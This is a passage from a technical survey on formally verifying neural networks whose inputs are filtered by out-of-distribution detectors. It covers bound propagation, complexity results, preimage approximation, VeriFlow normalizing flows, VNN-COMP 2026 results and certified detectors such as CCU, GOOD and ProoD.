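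In the example, 2x lies between −2 and 2, so the upper line for c is x + 1, which reaches 2 at x = 1. The bound on the output is therefore 2, above the limit of 1.2. Even if we use the detector's condition to restrict x to at most 0.5, the same line allows outputs up to 1.5.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the box and bounding each part again. If we split at x = 0, no unit is unstable in either half. On the left, the output is 0. On the right, the score is 1 − x and the output is 2x, so a score of at least 0.5 implies an output of at most 1. The verifier discards both halves, which completes the proof. In larger problems, the verifier keeps splitting the parts it can't yet discard.

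The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines these techniques and runs them on a GPU. It uses gradient ascent to find the values of α that give the tightest bounds. It can split on unstable units as well as on inputs. This matters for images, because halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs once would produce 2^3,072 boxes.

Bound propagation loses precision with depth because each layer's approximation errors feed into the next. It also loses precision as the input box grows, because more units become unstable. Both problems affect queries about a whole accepted region, while depth is the main problem for a small box around one image.

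### Why the problem is hard in the worst case

*Reluplex* also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but a verification method that was always fast would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause of a formula true, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C".

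The proof translates 3-SAT into a question about a network. One version, close to a VNN-COMP benchmark called SAT ReLU, has exactly the form of a detector and a guarded network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true.

- The detector accepts only inputs whose coordinates are all exactly 0 or 1. For each coordinate x it computes x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 at both ends and positive in between. The score is minus the sum of these values, and the threshold is 0.
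- The guarded network checks the formula. For "A or B or not C" it computes max(0, C − A − B), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. It adds up the results for all clauses, and we call the output unacceptable if the sum is 0.

The 3-SAT formula then has a solution exactly when some accepted input produces an unacceptable output. A verifier that could answer all such queries quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

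*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and simple specifications, and that tightly restricting the weights doesn't make it easy. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also fills a gap in the other half of the argument, that counterexamples are easy to check. A counterexample is a list of real numbers, which could in principle have too many digits to write down, so the proof must bound how many digits they need.

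Counting the counterexamples is thought to be even harder. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove that it is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. Their proof relies on the translation giving exactly one counterexample for each solution, so the two counts are equal.

Their exact method runs two queries on each box, one for an input that violates the property and one for an input that satisfies it. If both exist, the method splits the box in half. In a toy example with two input variables and a grid of 10,201 points, it found 8,951 violations, or 87.7%. Such a percentage is even harder to compute for an accepted region, because the number of accepted inputs would also have to be counted, while the number of points in a box is known in advance.

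These results describe the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Four tools even solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which have up to 100 variables. With 100 variables, the detector in the translation accepts 2^100, or about 10^30, isolated points.

Other trained networks are still hard to verify. Before the contest, one of its organisers ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers trained to be robust and easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it left 2,994 unanswered. The unanswered share was 14% for one classifier and about 1% for two others. Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same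 property harder to prove.

NP-completeness doesn't rule out a proof for a particular detector and network, but engineers can't use it to predict how long the proof will take.

### Bounding the accepted region from outside

Another approach is to compute a simple set that contains the accepted region, then verify f on that set. Kotha and colleagues' algorithm, INVPROP, computes such a set for any set of outputs defined by linear conditions Hg(x) + d ≤ 0, where g is the network. For a detector, the only condition is t − s(x) ≤ 0.

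The algorithm encloses the preimage with flat walls. For a chosen direction c, it looks for a number m such that c·x ≥ m for every x in the preimage. Repeating this for other directions gives a convex set that contains the whole preimage. Finding the largest possible m is NP-complete, so INVPROP settles for a smaller one:

1. Compute limits for every unit by ordinary bound propagation.
2. Replace each unstable unit with the straight lines given above, which makes the problem linear.
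3. Choose numbers γ ≥ 0, add the term γ·(Hg(x) + d) to c·x, and find a lower bound on the sum over the whole input box. For inputs in the preimage the extra term is never positive, so this lower bound is a valid m.
4. Adjust γ and the slopes α by gradient ascent to raise m. Every choice gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can stop at any time.
5. Use the same procedure to tighten the limits of the units in all layers, and repeat until the bounds stop improving.

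Standard bound propagation lacks the last step because it passes information only forwards from the input. In the example, the condition s(x) ≥ 0.5 narrows the range of x from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5]. The upper line for c then becomes x + 0.5, so the output is at most 1, and the proof succeeds without splitting.

Kotha and colleagues tried INVPROP on a small out-of-distribution detector that classified points in a plane into two classes and had a third logit for unfamiliar inputs. The detector accepted a point if either class's logit was higher than the third. The encoded network had layers of 200, 200, 3 and 2 units, and they used 40 walls. They measured tightness by dividing the volume of the computed set by the volume of the true preimage, so a perfect result would be 1.

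| Method | Volume ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, one convex set | 1.47 | 1,562 seconds |
| INVPROP, one convex set | 4.39 | 3.8 seconds |
| INVPROP, one convex set in each quadrant | 1.14 | 12 seconds |

Even the exact solver can't reach 1 with a single convex set, because the accepted region isn't convex. Splitting the plane into four quadrants gave a tighter result than the exact solver in less than a hundredth of the time. About 12% of the resulting set still lies outside the accepted region, compared with 77% for INVPROP without splitting. If f fails only outside the accepted region, but within this larger set, the verifier can't prove the claim on the larger set, even though the claim is true for every accepted input.

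We can avoid part of this problem by giving INVPROP both conditions at once: a score of at least t and an unacceptable output. If INVPROP shows that no input meets both, it has proved the claim.

INVPROP also did well on control problems. For a drone with six state variables, it enclosed the states that lead to a collision in a box 257 times smaller than an earlier method's, in less than a third of the time. The researchers also used it on an object detector with 8,112 inputs and about 167,000 units, but only to check small changes to given images. Applying output conditions to only the last two intermediate layers raised the number proved from 48 to 54 out of 116 difficult cases. Tightening every layer takes time that grows with the square of the depth. The work did not enclose the accepted region of any image detector.

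### Approximating it from both sides

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, approximate a preimage from inside as well as outside. On a given box, bound propagation yields two linear functions with

L(x) ≤ s(x) − t ≤ U(x).

The inner set, where L(x) ≥ 0, contains only accepted inputs, and the outer set, where U(x) ≥ 0, contains every accepted input. The algorithm repeatedly picks a box, splits it on an input or an unstable unit, and adjusts the linear functions to enlarge the inner set or shrink the outer one. The result is a union of convex pieces that don't overlap.

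In the example, the inner set is empty at first because the lower bound on the score over the whole range is 0. One choice of U gives an outer set from −1 to 0.5. Splitting the range at x = 0 makes both sets exact, each with one piece from −0.5 to 0 and another from 0 to 0.5.

The first version of the method, in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), produced only inner sets. PREMAP chooses splits better, which roughly halved the time needed to reach the same precision. Zhang and colleagues report that PREMAP performs about as well as INVPROP on controllers and also handles image classifiers.

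Proving a property for every accepted input requires an outer set, which contains the whole accepted region, because an inner set omits some accepted inputs. Inner sets can support weaker claims, such as a proof that at least 90% of a box's volume has a given property. Unlike a test on random samples, such a proof establishes the 90% bound with certainty, but the remaining 10% could still contain every input that matters.

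Computing the exact volume of a preimage is at least as hard as the counting problem, so *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical guarantees instead of proof. Its method uses random decision trees to propose regions where a property holds, and samples more points to refine them. It guarantees, with high confidence, how much of the proposed area has the property and how much of the preimage that area covers. The method could still miss a small region of failures, such as the island around 10 in the earlier Gaussian example.

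### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. Alpha-beta-CROWN won, finding either a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%). Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came a close second. Alpha-beta-CROWN had also won the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

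| Problem | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Stability of a drone controller | 6 | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
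| Large ImageNet classifier (VGG16) | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Network size is a poor guide to what these results mean for an accepted region. The image problems test only whether a classifier keeps its answer when some pixels of a given image change slightly. The control problems involve far more of the input space. For the safety certificates, the verifier must cover every state within the system's limits. Three tools solved all 12 of these instances, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

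The drone problem comes closest to the query about a detector. Its precondition is c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is a learned function that should decrease as the drone settles into a stable state. The verifier therefore has to prove a property over a set defined by a trained function's output, as it would for an accepted region defined by s(x) ≥ t. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, but the next best tool solved only nine. A proof over the whole accepted region therefore looks feasible today with the best tools, for a controller with about six inputs and a small ReLU detector.

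Such a proof also relies on the verifier being correct. The organisers penalised alpha-beta-CROWN for one answer and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, for 94, because the answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Other errors may go unnoticed. On a set of small vision transformers, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while alpha-beta-CROWN claimed 123. ACT may have been better at this task, but it gave wrong answers elsewhere. A false proof would be hard to expose here because the test's designers had removed the instances with easily found counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

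Rounding also complicates the proof. Many verifiers model the detector with exact real numbers, but the deployed detector computes with limited precision and may accept an input whose exact score is slightly below t. If the rounding error has a known limit, an engineer can allow for it by proving the claim for a slightly lower threshold.

For images, the accepted region is vastly larger than a small box. The vision transformer problems let each of 3,072 pixel values change by up to 1/255 of its range in either direction. Covering the space of all such images would take about 10^6,468 boxes of that size. A verifier can discard many boxes at once when the bounds are tight, but over large parts of the space most units are unstable and the bounds are loose. Some VNN-COMP problems avoid this by describing images through the few inputs of a generative model, which gives a much smaller set than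 all pixel arrays.

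## Can the accepted region be built so that a verifier can use it?

Verifiers work best when the precondition limits a network's inputs, but a detector's condition limits an output. Some researchers avoid this mismatch by describing normal inputs as the outputs of a generative model. Such a model, G, turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into an input such as an image. If Z is a simple set of latent vectors, for example a box, then G(Z) can serve as the set of normal inputs. The claim to prove becomes:

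for every z in Z, f(G(z)) is acceptable.

The verifier treats G followed by f as one network with input set Z, so nobody has to describe the shape of G(Z).

### Generators as specifications

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) connected digit classifiers to generators in this way. Their classifiers were all more than 99% accurate on the MNIST test images, but between 92.82% and 97.66% accurate on images from a generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

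These figures come from random samples of z. Fijalkow and Gupta also defined a stronger property, which requires that for at least a fraction 1 − δ of latent vectors z, every latent vector within ε of z produces a correctly classified image. Estimating that fraction would have required a separate proof for each of about 10,000 samples. Each proof took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, so at one minute each, they would take about a week. Fijalkow and Gupta called this out of reach for the tools of the time and searched for failures instead.

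The tolerance δ is needed because generators produce some bad images. Five people looked at 100 generated digits, and four were either rubbish or looked like the wrong digit. A claim about every output of that generator would fail even for a classifier that matched human judgement.

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) proved properties of continuous sets of generated images. Their system, ApproxLine (later GenProve), encodes a photograph of a head and its mirror image as two latent vectors. The generator maps the line between these vectors to a series of images in which the head gradually turns. A ReLU network maps a straight line to a chain of straight segments, with bends where units switch on or off. ApproxLine computes these segments exactly, but when there are too many, it encloses groups of short ones in boxes.

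In one small example, a ReLU layer leaves a line in six segments, and ApproxLine encloses five of them, which account for 60% of the line, in a box. The sixth segment contains an error, but every point in the box gets the right class, which proves that the classifier is right on at least 60% of the line. The method worked on networks with nearly 100,000 units, but a line is a very small part of the set of normal images.

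Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, generalised the idea by letting specifications include any trained network. To check that a car brakes at stop signs, for example, they would train a second network to recognise stop signs and prove that the car's network outputs "decelerate" whenever the second network outputs "yes". They recommend training the second network on different data so that the two don't share systematic errors. If the second network misses a stop sign, the proof doesn't apply to that image. They also suggest using a network in the specification to restrict proofs to the data distribution, because counterexamples from outside it often have little value.

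VNN-COMP now includes several problems with generators. Ladner and colleagues describe one, cGAN, in which the generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree. The cGAN problem tests the generator itself. The aircraft taxiing problem is closer to a guarded system, because its controller receives generated images of the taxiway. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two latent variables that represent changes in the surroundings.

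Having so few inputs makes verification easier, but the proof then applies to almost no real images. Four numbers can describe only a four-dimensional surface in the space of all images. That surface has no volume, so a real camera image will almost never lie exactly on it, and a detector that accepted only images on the surface would reject nearly everything.

### How VeriFlow works

A normalizing flow avoids this problem because its latent vectors have as many dimensions as its inputs, and every input corresponds to exactly one latent vector. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, first released in 2024 and published in 2026) presents a flow designed specifically for verifiers. We write F for the map from latent vectors to inputs, so F⁻¹ maps an input back to its latent vector.

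The main component is the additive coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, leaves the first part unchanged, and adds a function of it to the second:

y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁).

The function m is an ordinary ReLU network and doesn't need to be invertible. Suppose m(u) = max(0, 2u − 4) and the input is (3, 1). Since m(3) = 2, the layer outputs (3, 1 + 2) = (3, 3). To recover the input, we compute m(3) = 2 again from the unchanged first number and subtract it from the second, which gives (3, 1).

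The layer shifts points without changing volumes. When the input is two numbers, the layer's matrix of derivatives has rows (1, 0) and (m′, 1), so its determinant is 1 for any m′. In many other flows, including Glow, the layers also multiply the second part of the input by a factor that depends on the first, so the determinant varies with the input.

VeriFlow places invertible affine maps around each coupling layer to mix the coordinates, and adds one more at the end to set the overall scale. The complete flow is piecewise affine, as verifiers require, and its Jacobian determinant is constant.

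### Why latent level sets become data level sets

The constant determinant makes the density level sets simple. By the change-of-variables formula, the log density of an input x is

log p(x) = log p_B(F⁻¹(x)) + c,

where p_B is the density of the latent vectors, called the base density, and c is the logarithm of the determinant's absolute value for F⁻¹. Because c is constant, log p(x) exceeds t exactly when the base log density at F⁻¹(x) exceeds t − c. So F maps the level set of the base density with threshold t − c onto the level set of the data density with threshold t. The two sets also have the same probability under the model, because the model generates an input by drawing z and computing F(z).

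This fails if the determinant varies. Suppose z follows the one-dimensional density ½e^(−|z|), and F leaves negative numbers unchanged but multiplies positive ones by 10. The base density exceeds 0.1 between −1.61 and 1.61, and F maps this interval to the one from −1.61 to 16.1. But stretching the positive side divides its density by 10, so the density there never exceeds 0.05. The true level set at 0.1 is only the interval from −1.61 to 0.

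The base density determines the shape of the latent set. With a standard Gaussian, the set is an ordinary ball, which requires a quadratic condition. With a standard Laplace distribution in d dimensions, the density is 2^(−d) e^(−‖z‖₁), where ‖z‖₁ is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The level sets are then

|z₁| + … + |z_d| ≤ r.

A verifier can express the level set |z₁| + … + |z_d| ≤ r with linear inequalities by adding a variable uᵢ for each coordinate and requiring uᵢ ≥ zᵢ, uᵢ ≥ −zᵢ and u₁ + … + u_d ≤ r. For 784 pixels, this takes 1,569 inequalities. If the base density instead depends on the largest absolute coordinate (the l-infinity norm), the level set is a box, with every zᵢ between −r and r.

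A box would be easier for many verifiers to handle, but the 2024 version of *VeriFlow* reports that early experiments with a base that gives a box had problems with fit quality. The published experiments use l1 bases.

### A Laplace base in 784 dimensions

Suppose the base is a standard Laplace distribution with one coordinate for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The absolute value of each coordinate has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the l1 norm has mean 784 and standard deviation √784 = 28. Almost all samples therefore have a norm within about 100 of 784.

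| Probability inside the level set | l1 radius |
|---|---|
| 1% | 720 |
| 50% | 784 |
| 95% | 831 |

The set that contains the "most typical 1%" is therefore nearly as wide as the one that contains 95%, although its volume is about 3 × 10⁴⁸ times smaller. Both sets also have the typical-set problem, because they contain the centre, where samples almost never fall. The chance that a sample has a norm below 600 is less than one in a trillion.

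The corners are a problem too. The point (720, 0, …, 0) belongs to the 1% set, but the largest coordinate of an ordinary sample is about 7. The flow had no training data near this corner, so F may turn it into an image unlike any digit. The 2024 version reports that solvers tend to return counterexamples from such extreme points, and images generated there often look out-of-distribution even for the 1% set.

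Abu Zaid and colleagues reduced the problem by switching to a log-normal distribution for the norm, with parameters 1.0 and 0.5. Half of its samples have a norm below 2.7, and 1% have a norm below about 0.85. The 1% set is now less than a third as wide as the 50% set, so its corners are much closer to ordinary samples. But this doesn't help with the 95% set, which a detector with few false alarms would need. That set has a radius of 6.2, and its corners are still about a hundred times as far out as the largest coordinate of an ordinary sample with the same norm.

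One could also cut off the corners directly. With the Laplace base, requiring every coordinate to lie between −20 and 20 excludes only about two samples in a million, and this condition is also linear. Removing the centre is harder, because a condition such as ‖z‖₁ ≥ 690 leaves a set with a hole in it. ReLU units can compute the absolute values exactly, but the verifier may then have to handle positive and negative values of many coordinates separately.

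### The experiments on handwritten digits

The 2024 version tested the approach on MNIST images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. The property to verify was that a classifier is confident whenever it recognises a particular digit. The solver's counterexamples looked like noise without the flow, but with the flow and its 1% set they looked like badly written sevens and eights, which are more useful to a developer.

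The 2024 version also reports proofs that a classifier labels every image from part of the 1% set for zeros as a zero. Proof time grew roughly in proportion to the classifier's depth, up to 15 layers. Larger latent sets caused more difficulty than deeper classifiers. Marabou, the solver descended from Reluplex, hit its 200-second time limit on a set that a tool based on bound propagation handled in 20 milliseconds.

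The 2026 version uses full-size images and first checks how well the flow fits. If the fit is good, F⁻¹ turns held-out digits into latent vectors that look like samples from the base distribution. Abu Zaid and colleagues tested two aspects of this:

- **Norm:** For the digit 0, the cumulative distribution of the norms differed from the intended one by at most 0.0375. Such a gap could easily arise by chance (p = 0.152). Most other digits gave similar results, though some failed the test.
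- **Radiality:** The latent vectors should also point in all directions as the base distribution predicts, with positive and negative coordinates equally common. Only about half of the 784 coordinates passed the sign test, and the test of directions failed with a p-value of practically zero.

They conclude that the learned level sets contain the true ones and probably some out-of-distribution inputs as well. It is plausible that they include out-of-distribution inputs, since the ball extends equally in all directions and the data don't. But it doesn't follow that they contain the true level sets, because a matching norm distribution shows only that each set contains about the right share of the data. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example at the start, the score −x also accepted 95% of the data, but its accepted region left out part of the true level set.

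The main experiment tests global robustness, which holds if, for every z in the level set and every image x′ within ε of F(z), the classifier gives F(z) and x′ the same class. Abu Zaid and colleagues used a flow for the digit zero with one coupling block and a two-layer classifier with 91% accuracy. With ε = 0.001, Marabou proved the property in 3.7 seconds. Checking more than about 170 images one at a time with Marabou, or about 160 with alpha-beta-CROWN's tools, took longer. MNIST has about 1,000 test images of each digit, so a single proof with the flow could be faster than checking them individually.

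However, the proof covered only a small box containing less than 1% of the intended level set, because Marabou behaved erratically with several networks in one query. The researchers took the individual images from the same box, which makes the comparison fair, but they acknowledge that the full set may take longer.

The gap may be far larger than "less than 1%" implies. The largest box inside an l1 ball in 784 dimensions has only about 10^−339 of the ball's volume. F scales all volumes equally, so the images generated from such a box make up the same share of the accepted region. Covering the ball with boxes is therefore infeasible, and a verifier has to handle the l1 condition directly.

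The paper also misstates how much of the dataset a proof would cover. It defines the level set for q as the one with probability q, but later says this set includes a 1 − q fraction of the dataset. By its definition, the fraction should be q. A proof for q = 0.01 would apply to about 1% of the data, but a developer who relied on the later sentence would expect 99%.

Some of the software problems may be temporary. Alpha-beta-CROWN could not handle the global query because it didn't support this kind of specification. VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the input format for verifiers, allows several networks in one specification. Ladner and colleagues report that most VNN-COMP tools could already read most problems written in the new format.

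### Separate clusters become connected

Because F is continuous, it maps connected sets to connected sets. A ball is connected, so the accepted region is too, even if the data form separate clusters.

A flow with a constant determinant can accept a large region that contains little data, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose half of the data follow a Gaussian with mean −5 and half a Gaussian with mean 5, both with standard deviation 1. The densest 95% lies in two intervals, from −6.96 to −3.04 and from 3.04 to 6.96. In one dimension, a flow with a constant determinant can only shift and scale, so its level sets are single intervals. The symmetric interval that contains 95% of the data runs from −6.64 to 6.64. Nearly half of it is the gap between the two dense intervals, which holds only 2.5% of the data.

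With more dimensions, the flow can bend the ball and make the connection between clusters very thin, but it can't remove that connection. If the base density falls steadily from the centre, the model's density also has just one peak, at F(0).

This connection can make the safety claim false. Suppose one flow covers all ten digits, and the classifier recognises at least one accepted image of a 0 and one of a 1. The accepted region contains a continuous path of images between them, and the classifier's answer must change somewhere along that path. Images on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together, so global robustness fails for every ε above zero. Global robustness can hold on a connected region only if the classifier gives every image in it the same class.

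Training a separate flow for each digit, as Abu Zaid and colleagues did, avoids this conflict. The detector then accepts an image if any of the ten flows accepts it, and the verifier needs ten proofs. But a single digit may also have separate clusters, such as sevens with and without a crossbar. Connections between clusters matter less for a controller with a continuous output, because its output may be acceptable all along them.

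### When the flow fits badly

A proof over F's level set depends on how well F describes normal inputs. VeriFlow fitted the data better than MACow, an earlier flow with a constant determinant, on all 13 image collections that Abu Zaid and colleagues tried. However, the two flows used different base distributions and training settings. A flow that fits familiar data better can still accept unfamiliar inputs. A flow like VeriFlow could make the same error as Nalisnick and colleagues' constant-volume Glow, which gave house numbers a higher density than photographs.

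Including strange inputs in the level set makes the claim harder to prove, but a successful proof also covers those inputs. The proof doesn't cover normal inputs that the level set leaves out, however common they are in use. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses generators to specify real-world changes to images and recommends that people check both the changes the generator has learned and the counterexamples the verifier finds.

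### The proof and the detector must use the same set

A proof over F's level set protects a deployed system only if the system rejects everything outside that set. A flow makes this possible because its inverse is cheap to compute. The complete procedure would be:

1. Train the flow F and then leave it unchanged.
2. Compute ‖F⁻¹(x)‖₁ for held-out inputs, and choose a radius r that accepts, say, 95% of them.
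3. Prove that f(F(z)) is acceptable for every z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ r.
4. In operation, compute F⁻¹(x) for each input x, and reject x if the norm exceeds r.

The accepted region is then the same as the set in the proof, except for rounding errors, which a slightly larger radius in step 3 can cover. If the flow misrepresents the data, the claim about accepted inputs is still true, but there will be more false alarms or a larger set to verify.

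If the system uses a different detector, such as one based on the Mahalanobis score, the proof doesn't cover inputs that the detector accepts but that lie outside the level set. The verified set must also be large enough to be useful. A detector that accepted only VeriFlow's 1% set would reject about 99% of normal inputs, and the published proofs cover only part of such a set or a small box. The experiments in *VeriFlow* therefore demonstrate step 3 on a very small scale, and they don't include a detector that enforces the same set.

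Flows of this kind can work as detectors. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, show that training one with a Gaussian base amounts to minimising

average of ‖F⁻¹(x) − c‖² − log |det|,

where c is a fixed centre and det is the determinant of F⁻¹. The first term pulls the training data towards the centre. An established detector called Deep SVDD uses this term too, but its network can collapse by mapping every input to the centre. The second term prevents this by penalising a map that shrinks volumes. When they put these flows into three existing detectors for industrial inspection, in place of flows with varying determinants, detection improved and training became more stable.

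Those three detectors apply the flow to the features of a pretrained network, so the latent ball describes a set of features instead of a set of images. This can still support a proof if the guarded network computes its output from the same features, f(x) = h(φ(x)). If the verifier proves that h gives an acceptable output for every feature vector in the flow's level set, the claim holds for every image the detector accepts, and nobody has to compute the preimage. The level set may include feature vectors that no image produces, which can make a true claim impossible to prove this way. The image does not appear in the proof, so the postcondition can constrain only the output, for example by limiting a steering angle. Feature collapse can still make the system accept unfamiliar images, and for these the proof guarantees only that the output stays within the limit.

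## Can a detector be proved to reject what it should?

The proofs discussed so far are about the guarded network and take the accepted region as given. Another approach is to prove that the detector rejects certain inputs, so the network never acts on them.

Detection rates can't prove that a detector rejects everything it should, because they are averages. If a detector rejects 99.9% of the unfamiliar images in a test, someone who tries 5,000 different images of the same kind has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one accepted. An adversary can improve those odds by changing an image until it passes.

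### Small changes that get an input accepted

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives an example in which the score is a classifier's confidence. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and, using a method called outlier exposure, on outlier images for which confident answers were penalised. This worked well on a photograph of a chimpanzee, which the classifier labelled "dog" with only 15% confidence. The researchers then changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly visible, and the confidence rose to 100%.

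Attackers usually find such changes by computing how the score responds to each pixel, then raising the score in many small steps. To measure the effect, researchers replace each out-of-distribution image with the highest-scoring version within the permitted range and compute the AUROC again. Nobody can compute this worst-case AUROC exactly for a large network, but an attack gives an upper limit, because a better attack might lower it further, and a proof gives a lower limit.

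Density-based scores have the same weakness. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) attacked ten methods, starting from images of random pixels. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 1.00 on the original noise and 0.00 after the attack. The attack could make any change covered by their own method's guarantee, so the changes may have been visible.

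A detector may survive an attack only because the attack was weak. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retested ACET and ATOM, two defences that train on attacked outliers, and found them much less robust than earlier work had reported. Such training can make the score completely flat around outliers, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow, so a good attack needs many starting points. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, still describe the leading newer detectors as highly susceptible to attack.

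### CCU: low confidence far from the data

Meinke and Hein's own method, CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty), combines a classifier with two density estimates. One, p(x|i), describes normal inputs, and the other, p(x|o), describes a broad collection of other images. Each is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. The final probability of class y is

p(y|x) = [ p(y|x,i) p(x|i) + λ p(x|o)/M ] / [ p(x|i) + λ p(x|o) ],

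where p(y|x,i) is the classifier's answer, M is the number of classes and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to normal inputs, which they set to 1. Where the normal density is much higher, the classifier's answer passes through almost unchanged. Where the other density is much higher, every class gets a probability of about 1/M.

The guarantee depends on every Gaussian for the other images being wider than every Gaussian for normal ones. Far from the data, the wider Gaussians have much higher density, so the confidence approaches 1/M whatever the classifier outputs. For any ε > 0, Meinke and Hein give an explicit distance from the training data beyond which the confidence is at most (1 + ε)/M.

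Suppose there are ten classes and one input number. The density of normal inputs is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other density is a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation 2. The ratio of the two densities at x is 2e^(−3x²/8). Even if the classifier is completely certain, the final confidence is at most 70% at x = 0, 16% at x = 3 and 10.4% at x = 4. A detector that requires a confidence of at least 50% therefore accepts only a bounded set of inputs, which is usually not true of ordinary ReLU classifiers.

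A second guarantee limits the confidence throughout a ball around a chosen input. It combines the highest value the normal density could have in the ball with the lowest value the other density could have there. For the stretch from 3 to 5 in the example, it uses the normal density at 3 and the other density at 5. This gives a limit of 40%, although the confidence never exceeds 16% in that stretch.

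On CIFAR-10, CCU misclassified 5.8% of test images, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary classifier. It also guaranteed that confidence would not exceed 11% in balls around random noise. But its mixtures of Gaussians are too crude to separate photographs of dogs from those of chimpanzees. Bitterwolf and colleagues raised CCU's confidence on one photograph of a chimpanzee from 18% to 99%, and found that its guarantees were vacuous when they allowed every pixel to change slightly.

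### GOOD: interval bounds around outliers

GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), a method by Bitterwolf and colleagues, is meant for images closer to the data. It uses interval bound propagation, a simple form of bound propagation that stores only a lowest and a highest value for each unit. It calculates the next unit's highest value by combining positive weights with the highest inputs and negative weights with the lowest.

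Take a network with two hidden units and a score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), s = 1 + h₁ − 2h₂.

The outlier (0.2, 0.6) has a score of 0.5. We want to know how high the score can get if each input changes by at most 0.1.

1. x₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.7.
2. h₁ lies between 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.3 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.5.
3. h₂ lies between 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.
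4. s is at most 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1.

If the threshold is 1.2, this proves that the detector rejects every input in the square. With a threshold of 1, the proof fails, although the true maximum is 0.9, at (0.3, 0.5). The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 0.5 only when x₂ is 0.7, while h₂ falls to 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.5.

GOOD applies this calculation to the differences between a classifier's logits. If no logit can exceed another by more than 1 anywhere in the ball, the confidence of a ten-class classifier is at most 1/(1 + 9e^(−1)), or 23%. Training reduces these differences around outlier images while the classifier learns the normal task. The resulting classifier's confidence on the chimpanzee image stays below 22.7% after any change of up to 0.01 per pixel.

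GOOD100 applies the bound to all training outliers. Some of these outliers look like normal images, and forcing low confidence around them also lowers confidence on normal images. A variant, GOOD80, therefore applies the bound only to the easiest 80% of outliers.

The results depend strongly on the task. For a house-number classifier, GOOD100 guaranteed an AUROC of at least 0.973 on each of four unfamiliar datasets under changes of up to 0.03, with 96.3% accuracy. For a handwritten-digit classifier, it separated unmodified letters from digits with an AUROC of 0.990, but the guaranteed AUROC under changes of up to 0.3 was only 0.033.

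On CIFAR-10, GOOD80 had the same 90.1% accuracy as ordinary training with the same architecture. Deeper classifiers reach about 95%, but GOOD needs a shallow network because interval bounds become very loose in deep ones.

### ProoD: a separate certified detector

ProoD, which Meinke and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this loss by leaving the classifier alone. A small second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability p(i|x) that an input is normal. The final probability of class y is

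p(y|x) = p(y|x,i) p(i|x) + (1 − p(i|x))/M.

Only the discriminator needs interval bounds, so the classifier can have any architecture. Suppose there are ten classes and the bounds show that p(i|x) is at most 0.2 throughout a ball. Then even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, the final confidence is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28.

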